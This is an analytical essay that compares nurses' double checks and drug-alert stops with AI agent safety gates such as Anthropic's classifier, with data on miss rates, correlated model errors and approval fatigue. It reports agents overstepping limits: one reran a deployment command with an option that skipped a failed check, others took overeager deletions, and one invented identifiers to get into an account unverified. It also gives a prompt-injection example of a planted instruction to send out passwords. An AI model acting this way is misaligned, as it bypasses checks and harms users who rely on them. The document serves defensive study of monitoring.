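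Cymek also describes an earlier experiment in which people proofread a document after someone else. They spent less time and missed more errors if the first reader had been highly reliable, but not if the first reader had been careless. A reliable first checker can therefore make the second less effective, which is a problem for a hospital that adds a nurse's check after a very accurate machine.

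### The case for keeping a second nurse

Westbrook, who argues against mandatory double checks, writes that the practice spread from the 1960s by analogy with backup systems in engineering, without anyone testing whether it reduced errors on a ward. She estimates that it takes up about A$5 million of nursing time a day across Australia. Errors did not measurably rise after the Michigan intensive care unit removed its mandatory checks. Fylan and colleagues, who are testing single checks in England, cite a 2023 review of high-risk industries such as aviation and chemical processing, which found that having two people did not improve error detection.

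Westbrook overstates one result. She writes that nurses in the 2026 trial were 10% less likely to detect planted errors when working in pairs than when working alone. That can only be true of the nurses individually, because pairs as a whole detected more errors than nurses working alone. Hospitals care mainly about whether anyone catches the error, so the result for pairs matters more.

ISMP published its argument in 2019, before either of Westbrook's two studies, but its main reply still applies to the Sydney results. Nurses there had to double-check about 70% of all doses and almost never did so independently, whereas ISMP wants to limit double-checks to a short list so that nurses have time to do them properly. Nobody has shown that this works on a ward, and a clear written policy in Sydney produced only 1% compliance, so a hospital that adopts a short list needs to observe what its nurses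 do.

Some of ISMP's numbers are also optimistic. It says that independent double checks can detect up to 95% of errors, enough to cut an error rate of 10% to 0.5%. The studies that reached 95% tested checks of drug orders and dispensed drugs. In Douglass's simulation, two nurses caught the wrong dose only a third of the time. In another simulation that ISMP cites, second nurses with a general checklist caught just 15% of wrong-patient errors. With a checklist that included an instruction to verify the patient's identity, they caught 80%. The wording of a check can matter more than having a second person.

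The two sides are closer than their articles' titles suggest, and disagree mainly about whether a second check should ever be compulsory. Calculations are probably the best candidates for a compulsory check. Pfeiffer and colleagues point out that a second person can count tablets or work out a dose without seeing the first answer, and then compare the two. Checking a label against an order can't be fully independent in this way, because the nurse has to read both. Westbrook's alternative also has a weakness. The least experienced nurses in Sydney were the most likely to request a second check, but early-career nurses gained nothing from one in the trial.

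### What Anthropic's second model can see

Anthropic's classifier is closer to an independent double check than almost anything the observers saw in Sydney. It receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results of earlier calls. The equivalent on a ward would be a second nurse who reads the order and looks at the syringe while the first nurse stays silent. The silence protects the second nurse from being falsely reassured, as some worried nurses were in Douglass's trial.

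The classifier can often stop an attack without the results of earlier calls. Suppose a file contains an instruction to send a project's passwords to a web address "for validation", and the agent tries to do it. The classifier never receives the file, but it can still block the call because the user did not ask to send passwords to an outside address. Anthropic separately scans incoming text for such instructions and warns the agent when it finds something suspicious.

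When Anthropic added the explanations and results to the classifier's input, it did worse on real cases of overeager behaviour. Anthropic thinks this is because a shorter record is easier to read and leaves less room for the agent's own framing. That test set had only 52 actions, so a few decisions could account for the difference. When Anthropic left out the user's messages as well as the explanations and results, the classifier missed the fewest dangerous actions, but it also blocked things the user had plainly requested. This makes sense, since it couldn't compare the action with the request, just as someone checking a dose can't verify it without the order.

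The restricted view has a drawback, which Anthropic accepts. In the "cancel my job" case, the agent's query may have shown that the user had only one job, numbered 48213. The classifier receives a request to delete job 48213 and a user message with no job number, so it can't confirm the target. Blocking the deletion may stop a correct action, while allowing it means relying on a guess that the classifier can't check.

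A nurse doing an independent check doesn't have this problem, because she can look directly at the patient's wristband and record. A developer could give the classifier similar access by having an ordinary program look up the job's owner and pass on only that field. The agent would then be unable to slant the description of the job, and a short field holding a user's ID leaves little room for an attacker's instructions. The lookup takes time, and a developer has to write one for each kind of target.

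Removing the explanations can also hide a warning. For example, an agent might write that it isn't sure which job the user meant and then delete one anyway. A separate monitor that reads the agent's reasoning could detect this. Anthropic considers the two methods complementary, because the monitor can find a bad motive behind a harmless-looking action, while the classifier can block a dangerous action even if the agent hides its motive.

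### Mistakes that models share

Keeping the agent's explanations from a second model prevents one kind of priming, but the two models may still make the same mistake independently. According to ISMP, a second person will rarely repeat an error that starts in one person's head, such as a slip in arithmetic, but something in the surroundings, such as a confusing label, can easily mislead both people. Two jobs with nearly identical names can likewise confuse any model that reads them.

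*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models give the same wrong answer. In one dataset, 71 models answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. With three wrong answers to choose from, random choice would produce agreement 33% of the time. In a second dataset, with 349 models and usually more answers per question, the average was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice.

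Models from the same company agreed more often in their errors, but using a checker from a different company only partly solves the problem. In the 71-model dataset, a shared company added just 2.2 percentage points to the agreement rate after Kim and colleagues allowed for accuracy. In the larger dataset it added 6.6 points, and a shared underlying design added another 7.6. More accurate models also had more errors in common, even when they came from different companies. They still make fewer mistakes overall, so this is no reason to choose a bad checker, but their remaining errors are harder for a second good model to catch.

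Random choice is a weak baseline, however, because some wrong answers are tempting enough that two people who had never met might both choose them. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) uses a stricter comparison that accounts for which wrong answers each model tends to give. On 46 difficult questions, it found signs that GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, shared errors with Anthropic's Claude models. The sample was too small to be sure, and one comparison, based on 12 questions, was not statistically significant. The models tended to be confident in the errors they shared, so a developer can't rely on low confidence to identify them.

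In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), when several models got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

A simple model shows why extra checkers of the same kind soon stop helping. Suppose that a share *s* of the agent's errors come from a misreading that all the checkers have in common, and that each checker independently catches a share *d* of the other errors. Then *n* checkers together catch

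(1 − *s*) × (1 − (1 − *d*)ⁿ)

The table uses an invented value of 80% for *d*.

| Share of errors that all checkers miss | One checker | Two checkers | Five checkers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80% | 96% | Nearly 100% |
| 25% | 60% | 72% | 75% |
| 50% | 40% | 48% | 50% |

If five checkers share half of the agent's errors, together they catch 50% of the errors. A single checker that shares only a quarter of them catches 60% and uses a fifth of the computation. Wrongful blocks also add up if any one checker can stop an action. Five checkers that each wrongly block 0.4% of harmless actions could together block about 2%.

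None of these studies tested models on tool calls, where an agent doesn't choose from a fixed list of answers, and most of the models in Kim and colleagues' study are now old. A designer needs to know what share of an agent's harmful actions a second model would also accept, and multiple-choice tests provide only indirect evidence of that.

### Whether models favour their own output

Researchers also worry that a model will rate its own work too highly, so many developers use a different model as the judge. Kim and colleagues tested a related problem by using one model's answers as the answer key for marking other models. Each judge overrated models less accurate than itself, and some especially overrated models from the same company.

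This bias can arise without favouritism, because if the judge and the other model both choose the same wrong answer, the judge marks it as correct. The experiment therefore provides evidence about shared errors, but not about whether a model gives higher ratings to text in its own style.

The judges also underrated models more accurate than themselves, because they marked a right answer wrong whenever their own was wrong. A weak checker in front of a strong agent could likewise accept mistakes it shares with the agent and block correct actions it misunderstands. This is relevant to Claude Code, where a fixed model normally reviews the actions of whichever Claude model the user has chosen.

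### Giving the second checker a different job

Anthropic partly avoids the problem by giving its classifier a different task from the agent's. The agent has to work out which job the user meant, while the classifier has to check whether the user's words covered deleting that particular job. A model that would have made the same guess can still detect that the user never named the job. The checklist that raised detection of wrong-patient errors from 15% to 80% also worked by giving the second nurse something specific to verify.

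A program that looks up the job's owner goes further, because it doesn't interpret the user's words and so can't misread them as the agent might.

Where no program can settle the matter, a developer could borrow the method that Pfeiffer and colleagues recommend for counting tablets. A second model would receive the user's request and the list of jobs on the cluster, but not the agent's choice. It would pick a job itself, and a program would compare the two job numbers. If they differed, the agent would have to ask the user. This would catch a random slip, such as two swapped digits, but not a misreading that both models share. Because the second model would have to read the cluster's response, an attacker's text could reach it too.

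The Colombian law results suggest that disagreement among models is worth acting on, even though a majority vote is not. On 98.4% of questions, at least one of the 15 models was right. If the best model was one of the 15, another model was right on about 83% of the questions the best model got wrong. A majority vote discards that disagreement. A gate could instead ask the user when models disagree, but with 15 models, at least one would also disagree with many correct actions. A single checker chosen because it has different information would lead to far fewer questions to the user.

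## Deciding whether a failed check blocks, asks or warns

When a check fails, either the action or the check is wrong. The designer has to decide in advance how the system will respond, and five responses are common.

| Response | On a ward | With an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Warn | The doctor sees a message and can ignore it. | The software adds a warning to the text the agent reads. |
| Require a reason | The doctor types a reason and goes ahead. | The agent writes a justification and goes ahead. |
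| Ask a person | A pharmacist phones the doctor about the order. | The user approves or rejects the call. |
| Refuse and continue | The pump rejects a rate, and the nurse enters a lower one. | The agent receives the refusal and tries another way. |
| Stop the task | The pharmacist cancels the order, and the doctor has to start again. | The session ends. |

Hospital researchers call the stronger responses to a failed check hard stops and the weaker ones soft stops. TechTarget's *Hard Stops in EHRs, Clinical Decision Support Can Improve Care* quotes definitions from a Yale review of 32 articles. A soft stop lets the doctor proceed after entering a reason, while a hard stop either blocks her entirely or requires someone else to override it. A passive alert gives her information and requires no response.

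Requiring a reason is probably an even weaker barrier for an agent than for a doctor, because a language model can write a plausible reason for almost anything in seconds. The reason may still help someone investigate an incident later.

A warning makes more sense when it is too late to block the action. When one agent in Anthropic's Claude Code hands part of a task to another, a classifier reviews everything the second agent did before the first agent receives the results. If the classifier finds a problem, Claude Code still delivers the results but attaches a security warning. Withholding them wouldn't undo what the second agent had already done, and they may still be useful.

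### A near hard stop in Philadelphia

Septra, the antibiotic in Pablo Garcia's overdose, is a brand of trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole. It makes bleeding more likely in patients who take warfarin, a drug that slows blood clotting. Brian Strom of the University of Pennsylvania called this one of the "very, very few" drug interactions known to matter, according to Penn Medicine, the university's health system. In August 2006 his team began a randomised trial of a stronger alert with 1,981 clinicians, nearly all of them resident doctors, at two Philadelphia hospitals.

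Half of the clinicians received what the team called a "nearly hard stop". If they ordered both drugs together, or ordered one for a patient already on the other, they saw a pop-up message that the computer could not process the order. According to HealthExec's *AIM Feature*, they could get past the stop by entering that the antibiotic was to prevent one particular kind of pneumonia, or by phoning the pharmacist.

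The team counted a response as desired if the doctor did not reorder the drug within ten minutes. That happened after 57.2% of 194 alerts, compared with 13.5% of 148 in the control group.

The trial ended early, in February 2007, because four patients in the near-hard-stop group had treatment delayed, two for the antibiotic and two for warfarin. The delays lasted up to three days, according to International Business Times' *Automatic drug safety system can delay treatment*. Strom thought the doctors had probably been interrupted partway through an order and never phoned the pharmacist. Penn Medicine reports that none of the four came to harm. But in an editorial published with the trial, David Bates of Brigham and Women's Hospital wrote that going without the best antibiotic was a greater risk to these patients than the interaction.

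If the near hard stop accounts for the whole difference between the groups, it produced about 85 extra desired responses, or about 21 for each of the four known delays. Whether that benefit justifies the delays depends on how many of those 85 patients would otherwise have bled, which can't be determined from a count of orders. The trial also counted a response as desired whenever the doctor didn't reorder within ten minutes, whether the doctor had given up a dangerous combination or forgotten to finish a necessary order. Some or all of the four delays may therefore have been counted as successes.

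The researchers found the delays because the hospital's ethics board had allowed the trial on condition that they monitor patients for harm. The board had first rejected the trial because it thought the alert would obviously work, so leaving the control group without it would be unethical.

### What the control group saw

Sources differ on what the control group received. PSNet's *Unintended effects of a computerized physician order entry nearly hard-stop alert* (2016) says it received "a less stringent warning", which sounds like a pop-up that doctors could dismiss. The trial's registry entry, reproduced in ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Computer Stop Order Alert to Prevent Concurrent Prescribing of Trimethoprim/Sulfamethoxazole and Warfarin*, describes the hospitals' existing practice, in which a pharmacist recommended that the doctor stop the joint order. Penn Medicine also describes a pharmacist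 intervention, and International Business Times specifies a phone call.

The registry and the hospital's own account are the better evidence, so the control group most likely got a call from a pharmacist and no new on-screen warning. The 148 control "alerts" would then be orders that the computer logged without displaying anything.

The trial therefore compared a refusal at the moment of ordering with a colleague's later advice, not a hard stop with a soft stop. The ten-minute limit also favours the refusal, since a pharmacist who phoned after half an hour and changed the doctor's mind would probably not have counted as a success. The true difference in how many patients received both drugs may be smaller than the gap between 57.2% and 13.5%.

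Many joint orders still went through despite the calls. In slides on the background to the trial, the university's Center for Clinical Epidemiology and Biostatistics (CCEB) noted that 166 inpatients had received both drugs even though pharmacists were already intervening. Not all of these were mistakes. Penn Medicine says HIV patients, for example, sometimes need both.

After the trial, the two hospitals used a system in which a joint order prompts a pharmacist to phone the prescriber. The near hard stop had relied on the doctor to phone, and if she forgot, nobody else knew that the patient was waiting. An agent's gate has the same weakness if it blocks a step and relies on the agent to tell the user, because the step may get lost in a long task. It is safer for the gate to send the question to the user and keep the question open until someone answers.

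### An alert that doctors could answer and pass

The same team ran a second trial at the same time, with an alert that was much easier to get past. The alert concerned warfarin and non-steroidal anti-inflammatory drugs (NSAIDs), common painkillers such as ibuprofen. According to ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Warfarin and Non-Steroidal Anti-Inflammatory Drugs (NSAID) Customized Alert*, the new alert made the doctor pause and enter a reason for overriding it. Doctors in the control group saw an ordinary message box. Strom, Schinnar and colleagues (2010) reported the results in *Randomized clinical trial of a customized electronic alert requiring an affirmative response*.

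| | Warfarin with the antibiotic | Warfarin with a painkiller |
|---|---|---|
| New alert | Refuses the order, with two ways past | Asks for a reason, then lets the order through |
| Control group | Call from a pharmacist | Message box |
| Desired response to the new alert | 57.2% (111 of 194) | 25% (114 of 464) |
| Desired response in the control group | 13.5% (20 of 148) | 28% (154 of 560) |
| Adjusted odds ratio for an undesired order (95% confidence interval) | 0.12 (0.045–0.33) | 1.22 (0.69–2.16) |

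Having to give a reason made no detectable difference. The confidence interval includes both a modest benefit and a doubling of the odds of an undesired order, but it excludes an effect as large as that of the near hard stop.

The two trials differed in more than whether the system refused the order, so they can't show that only a refusal works. Doctors may worry less about a painkiller than about this antibiotic, and the control groups received different things. The Yale review found four direct comparisons, which are better evidence. Three favoured hard stops, and the fourth, on reminders to renew orders for physical restraints, found no difference. None of the four compared how many patients came to harm, so there is much better evidence that hard stops change what doctors do than that they make patients safer.

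Strom recommended keeping hard stops for cases with no acceptable reason to go ahead, such as prescribing isotretinoin, an acne drug that causes birth defects, to a pregnant woman. Joint orders for warfarin and the antibiotic aren't such a case, because some patients need both. In the earlier rule for when a check is worth running, B (the harm from a wrongful stop) was a few minutes of someone's time. For a patient with a serious infection, B can be larger than L, the loss the check was meant to prevent.

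### Anthropic's two-stage classifier

Anthropic's classifier makes a similar trade-off between missing dangerous actions and stopping safe ones. In the version the company described in March 2026, a fast filter first gives a one-word verdict to block or allow each action, with instructions to block when in doubt. Most actions pass the filter and run. A second stage reviews the rest, reasoning step by step before deciding whether to block them. Only the final instruction differs between the stages, so the second can reuse nearly all of the first one's processing.

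| | Ordinary actions wrongly blocked | Overeager actions missed | Simulated data leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage can cancel a block but can't add one, so it can only raise the miss rate. It cancels about 95% of the fast filter's mistaken blocks. It also cancels about 11% of the correct blocks on overeager actions, often because it classifies a vague request as permission.

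How worthwhile that trade-off is depends on how common dangerous actions are. Suppose 100 of an agent's 100,000 actions are dangerous, the same one-in-1,000 rate as in the earlier example.

| | Fast filter alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous actions caught | 93 | 83 |
| Harmless actions stopped | About 8,500 | About 400 |
| Share of stops that are correct | About 1 in 92 | About 1 in 6 |

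The fast filter wrongly blocks fewer than one in ten harmless actions, but nearly all of its blocks are mistakes because harmless actions outnumber dangerous ones by 999 to one. Even with both stages of the classifier, five out of six blocks are mistakes. If only ten actions in 100,000 were dangerous, the full classifier would block about eight of them and about 400 harmless ones.

Dropping the second stage would catch ten more dangerous actions but stop about 8,100 more harmless ones, or roughly 800 for each extra catch. If a wrongful stop costs $5, as assumed earlier, dropping the stage is worthwhile only when a dangerous action loses more than about $4,000. If a wrongful stop costs five cents, that threshold falls to about $40. How strict a check should be therefore depends heavily on what happens after it blocks an action.

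The example combines rates from different datasets. The rate of wrongful blocks comes from 10,000 ordinary tool calls by Anthropic employees, while the miss rate comes from 52 overeager actions that employees had refused or that someone flagged afterwards. Those 52 may not be typical, because the set excludes overeager actions that no one noticed. With so few cases, the 95% confidence interval for the 17% miss rate runs from about 9% to 30%, so the full classifier might catch between 70 and 91 of the 100. Anthropic also adjusted the fast filter using the same 52 actions, so its 6.6% miss rate would probably be higher on new ones. These figures are for an earlier version of the classifier, which ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6.

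### Refusing and letting the agent continue

Anthropic limits the disruption from a wrongful block by letting the agent carry on, and writes that such a block results in one retry. The tool call returns the refusal and the reason for it, with an instruction to look for a safer path and not to bypass the block. For example, if the classifier stops an agent from deleting old branches on a shared server, the agent can list them for the user and continue with the rest of the task.

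This matters most in long sessions. At a wrongful-block rate of 0.4%, an agent that takes 200 harmless actions has a 55% chance of being wrongly blocked at least once. If every block ended the session, more than half of these sessions would fail needlessly.

The drawback is that a refused agent gets another chance to do harm. In one case from Anthropic's incident log, an agent's deployment command failed a preliminary check, and the agent ran it again with an option that skips the check. If a classifier misses 17% of harmful attempts and judges each one independently, an agent that tries three times has a 43% chance of getting at least one through. The true figure would probably be lower, because repeated attempts at the same thing are similar and the classifier would tend to judge them alike, but a limit on retries is still necessary.

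Claude Code hands the decision to a person after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. In automated runs with no one to ask, it ends the process. Three blocks in a row are very unlikely to be unrelated errors. If the classifier wrongly blocks 0.4% of harmless actions, the chance of it independently blocking any three is about 1 in 16 million. More likely, the agent keeps trying to do something the user wouldn't want or the classifier keeps misreading the same request, and a person is useful in both cases.

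The limit of 20 is easier to reach by accident. An agent would reach it after about 5,000 harmless actions on average, or about 235 with the fast filter alone. At that lower figure, the user would again be interrupted frequently.

### When agents don't recover from a block

Anthropic reports that a wrongly blocked agent "usually finds an alternative path", but gives no figure. *The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) measured what happened after blocks in simulated customer service for an airline and a shop. The earlier figure of 94% of unsafe actions blocked comes from this study.

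Sah and colleagues tested two small open-weight models (20 billion and 9 billion parameters) on 165 tasks, using three designs. In the simplest, the model's tool calls ran unchecked. In the other two, the same model also acted as planner and checker, and the checker could reject a call and explain why. One checker worked from general principles, while the other also had the company's rules, such as verifying a customer's identity before changing a booking. The table gives the share of tasks completed and, in brackets, the share completed without breaking a rule.

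| | No check | General check | Check with company rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20-billion model, airline | 22.7% (0.0%) | 25.3% (0.7%) | 23.3% (0.0%) |
| 20-billion model, shop | 21.2% (0.0%) | 20.0% (0.0%) | 21.5% (0.6%) |
| 9-billion model, airline | 28.7% (0.7%) | 26.0% (5.3%) | 25.3% (4.7%) |
| 9-billion model, shop | 4.9% (2.6%) | 5.5% (4.4%) | 5.5% (2.9%) |

Checking barely changed the share of tasks the agents completed, although the paper's title suggests it made them less successful. The "tax" was mostly extra computation. The designs with a planner and checker processed 2.0 to 2.8 times as much text, partly because of the planner.

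Sah and colleagues report that agents completed the task in at most 21% of runs with a block, and in almost none in some settings, but these agents failed most tasks anyway. In the two designs with a checker, they completed 21.3% of tasks when nothing went wrong, 18.7% when the checker had rejected something, and 7.7% when a tool had also returned an error. Success was only slightly lower after a block alone, and harder tasks may account for some of the difference.

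More worryingly, many completed tasks broke a rule. In one run without a checker, a customer wanted to change a delivery address but was reluctant to give personal details. The agent looked up "John Doe" with the postcode 12345, and the system let it into an account without verifying the customer's identity. The benchmark counted the task as a success. An audit found invented or unsupported identifiers like these in 93.7% of the larger model's runs in the shop.

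That is hard to reconcile with a checker that stops 94% of violations. More than 95% of rejections were followed by a proposal that the checker accepted, so many of the accepted proposals must have contained violations that only the audit found. The 94% probably covers only the violations the checker could detect. Sah and colleagues suggest having a program reject any identifier that does not appear in earlier tool results. This match check doesn't depend on a model detecting the problem.

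Refusals sometimes worked as intended. In an airline task, the agent tried to change a booking without checking the customer's identity. The checker rejected the call, named the rule and listed the documents that would satisfy it. Because the refusal included this next step, the agent was able to ask for the documents and finish the task correctly.

When the checker rejected three proposals in a row, the software let the last one run so that the experiment could continue, which a real gate shouldn't do. This happened in only 28 runs, one of which succeeded. The checker had given the same reason all three times, so more retries would probably not have helped. This supports Anthropic's decision to bring in a person after three blocks. Much larger models may recover far more often, so the recovery rates are a poor guide to current commercial agents.

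### Setting a threshold by calibration

Many checkers produce a score, and the developer has to decide how high it must be before the gate blocks. If the score were the true probability *p* that the action is wrong, the answer would follow from the two possible losses. Letting the action run loses *p*·*L* on average, and blocking it loses (1 − *p*)·*B*. Blocking is better when

*p* > *B* / (*B* + *L*)

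If wrongly stopping an action costs $5 and letting a wrong one through costs $50, the gate should block once the probability that the action is wrong reaches about 9%. If a wrong action would cost $20,000, that threshold drops to about 0.025%.

A language model's scores are seldom accurate enough for this. *Neuro-Symbolic Computer Use* (Suh, Nguyen and colleagues, September 2026) describes a way to choose the threshold from data. The system turns a repeated office task, such as filing expenses, into a program that can click and type. Before each step that changes something, a second model receives the screen, the step and its purpose, and answers "yes" or "no" to whether the step should run now. The score is the probability of "no" divided by the combined probability of "yes" and "no".

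The developer first runs the checker in "shadow mode", where it scores every step but blocks nothing. The developer then sorts the runs into successes and failures and works out what would have happened at each possible threshold. Here is an example with invented figures.

| Threshold | Successful runs it would have interrupted | Failed runs it would have interrupted |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 12% | 70% |
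| 0.7 | 7% | 60% |
| 0.8 | 4% | 45% |
| 0.9 | 1% | 20% |

The developer then sets a limit on interruptions of good runs and picks the lowest threshold that stays within it, because a higher one would catch fewer bad runs. With a limit of 5%, the threshold is 0.8.

Suh and colleagues tested two open-weight checkers from the Qwen family at a threshold of 0.78. They created 24 steps that should not run by starting working programs from unexpected states, such as with the document closed. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B interrupted at most 8.4% of correct runs but let 17 of the 24 bad steps through. Qwen3.8-27B let six through but interrupted 9.4% to 25.0% of correct runs, depending on the setting.

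The second model isn't necessarily the better checker, because 0.78 may be a stricter threshold for it than for the first. A fair comparison would set each model's threshold so that both interrupt the same share of correct runs. The rates also look worse than Anthropic's 0.4% partly because they are measured per run rather than per action. A checker that wrongly blocks 0.4% of actions would interrupt nearly 8% of runs with 20 checked actions each.

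After a block, the developer can have a general agent take over the task, repair the program or call a person. Suh and colleagues consider a wrongful block worse than a missed error, because people who automate a routine task expect it to run unattended. They hold this view only if irreversible steps, such as payments, have separate safeguards. Without those, the same limit on wrongful blocks would apply to payments and menu clicks.

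Their calibration also assumes that every step in a successful run was correct. By that standard, the agent that got into an account as "John Doe" did nothing wrong, and a threshold that would have stopped it counts as too strict. A developer who calibrates a gate this way should have someone check a sample of the successful runs for harmful steps before setting the threshold.

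## Keeping human approval attentive

When a gate can't settle a case, it usually passes the decision to a person, which helps only if the person reads the request. In the earlier example, one tool call in 1,000 was wrong and each prompt took 15 seconds, so a user who read every prompt would spend more than four hours to find one wrong call. By then she would have approved hundreds of harmless calls, and clicking "yes" without reading would have given the same result nearly every time.

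Hospitals ran into this problem long ago with the warnings that pop up when doctors order drugs. Researchers call it alert fatigue, in which people become less likely to respond appropriately to warnings when they receive many of them, or many useless ones.

### Why a high override rate proves little

Doctors override most warnings about drug interactions. O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed (2025), in *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance*, put the pooled override rate at 79.8%, with individual studies ranging from 55.4% to 95.7%. Over three years at one 793-bed teaching hospital, staff overrode 73.3% of warnings about allergies, drug interactions and duplicate drugs, and about 40% of the overrides were inappropriate.

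The other 60% were appropriate, because many warnings concern something the doctor already knows or has allowed for. The share varies widely with the type of warning. At the same hospital, 98% of overrides were appropriate for warnings about duplicate drugs, but only 2.2% for warnings to switch drugs because of the patient's kidneys.

The share of overrides judged appropriate also varies between studies. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, a review of 23 studies, found a range of 29.4% to 100%. In *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, reviewers judged 68.2% of 496 overrides appropriate, even though all of them came from the 62 primary care clinicians who overrode the most alerts. At the hospital in *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system*, doctors overrode 88.2% of warnings in the most severe category, but pharmacists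 recommended a change in only 3.2% of the overrides they reviewed.

The override rate is a poor measure of attention, especially when few warnings are relevant. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians’ Responses* reports that only 28 of 382 warnings were clinically relevant. The researchers had picked drugs whose warnings doctors often overrode, so other warnings were probably more useful. A doctor who dismissed all 382 unread would have been right about 93% of the time. Her override rate would have been 100%, compared with about 93% for a careful colleague who dismissed only the irrelevant ones.

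The two doctors differ on the few warnings that matter. In one intensive care study, about four in five overrides were appropriate, but the inappropriate ones were six times as likely to be associated with a definite or potential injury from the drug.

### Overload and desensitisation

Alert fatigue has at least two possible causes. A doctor may get too many warnings to sort the useful from the useless (overload), or may see one warning so often that she no longer notices it (desensitisation). A hospital can reduce overload by removing poor warnings, but to address desensitisation it would need to retire old warnings or change how they look.

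*Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) tested both explanations using three and a half years of records from 112 doctors and nurse practitioners at primary care clinics in and around New York. The clinics' software showed drug warnings and reminders to do things such as offer a vaccine. Clinicians accepted almost none of the drug warnings, so acceptance could hardly fall further, and the clearest results concern the reminders.

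Each additional reminder per visit was associated with a 30% lower acceptance rate. The table shows what this would mean if the extra reminders caused the drop and the 30% held at every level. It assumes clinicians accept 20% of reminders at three per visit, which is close to the actual medians.

| Reminders per visit | Share accepted | Accepted per 100 visits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41% | 41 |
| 2 | 29% | 57 |
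| 3 | 20% | 60 |
| 4 | 14% | 56 |
| 6 | 7% | 41 |

On these assumptions, clinicians would act on no more reminders with six per visit than with one.

About a quarter of reminders were repeats, already shown to the same clinician for the same patient that year. Each five-percentage-point increase in the share of repeats was also associated with 10% lower acceptance. Clinicians who had overridden a reminder once overrode 87.9% of its repeats, which is unsurprising because they had already made that decision. The number of patients a clinician saw made no detectable difference, so general busyness doesn't explain the results.

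The evidence for desensitisation was much weaker. Ancker and colleagues followed six newly introduced reminders, and only one, a flu vaccine reminder for older patients, showed an early peak followed by a fall. Many of those patients had probably been vaccinated elsewhere by late in the season.

Six reminders are too few to rule out desensitisation. The clinicians typically received more than 4,000 reminders a year, so they may have stopped noticing reminders in general before the new ones arrived. Ancker and colleagues also cite an earlier study in which responses to alerts about recruiting patients for a trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

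The overload result is also limited because it compares different clinicians. Those who get more reminders tend to have sicker patients and may have good reasons to put off a routine test. Ancker and colleagues adjusted for how many illnesses patients had, but couldn't tell which reminders a clinician should have accepted.

The whole field has that problem. In *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026) examined 22 systematic reviews. Only one gave a rule for telling from data whether alert fatigue is present, and it used the number of alerts as a proxy. Only three reported whether overrides were appropriate. Ray and colleagues propose looking for a sustained fall in appropriate responses from an established baseline, after allowing for other causes. Most hospital figures don't measure fatigue by that standard.

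### One dangerous command among routine prompts

The equivalent figure for agents is the approval rate. Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts in Claude Code and suggests that many click through by reflex. The high rate is weak evidence of this, because if only one call in 1,000 were wrong, a user who checked every call carefully and refused only the wrong ones would approve 99.9%.

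Anthropic's experiment is much better evidence, because it measured responses to a command that everyone should have refused. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for what they thought was a coding study. They worked in a purpose-built environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it was harmless because only the text had changed. Anthropic also ran its classifier on the same commands.

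| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

The testers stopped 143 of the commands (13.6%), and the classifier stopped 937 (89%). Testers who met the dangerous command early in a session stopped it about 17% of the time, compared with about 5% for those who had already seen 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat.

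### Weaknesses of the experiment

Anthropic was evaluating its own product and was about to make it the default, so it had a commercial interest in the result. The testers were also paid to work on code they would never see again, so they had much less reason to stop a destructive command than a programmer whose own work it would erase. On the other hand, people usually take more care when they know they are being evaluated.

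The commands also favoured the classifier because they were recognisably dangerous. A person's main advantage is knowing what she meant, such as which of two jobs she wanted to cancel. The testers had no jobs of their own, so they couldn't use this advantage.

The decline from 17% to 5% is the least certain result. Each tester saw only one planted command, so the two rates come from different people. Suppose a third of testers read every prompt and catch half of the dangerous commands, while the rest read nothing and catch none. Testers would then catch about 17% of the commands planted early. If careful readers work slowly and make up only a tenth of those who get past 50 prompts, testers would catch 5% of the commands planted after that point, even though nobody had become less attentive. Selection this strong may not have happened, but weaker selection could explain part of the decline.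 To measure fatigue in one person, Anthropic would have to plant several commands in the same session, and testers might become suspicious after the first.

Independent researchers have found much higher detection rates. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked people without software backgrounds to supervise a simulated agent through a day of emails, travel and purchases. Those who approved or denied each of its 18 actions blocked 59.6% of the actions that went beyond the assigned task. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, found that people shown an ordinary approval prompt blocked 45% of requests that broke the user's instructions.

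The most likely reason is that bad requests were common in both experiments, making up seven of Yan's 18 actions and half of Hossain's requests. People who keep finding problems have reason to keep looking, like the nurses who encountered an error in every second dose. Anthropic's single planted command is closer to ordinary work, where problems are rare.

Anthropic's exact percentages may therefore not apply to programmers working on their own projects. But to match the classifier, those programmers would have to catch more than six times as many obviously dangerous commands as the testers did, so the classifier probably does catch more of these commands than they would.

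Two other sources offer similar evidence. Anthropic examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged and found that 6.3% of those with manual approval involved serious harm the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. However, users choose their own mode, and those who choose manual approval may do riskier work. Another limitation is that a model graded the sessions.

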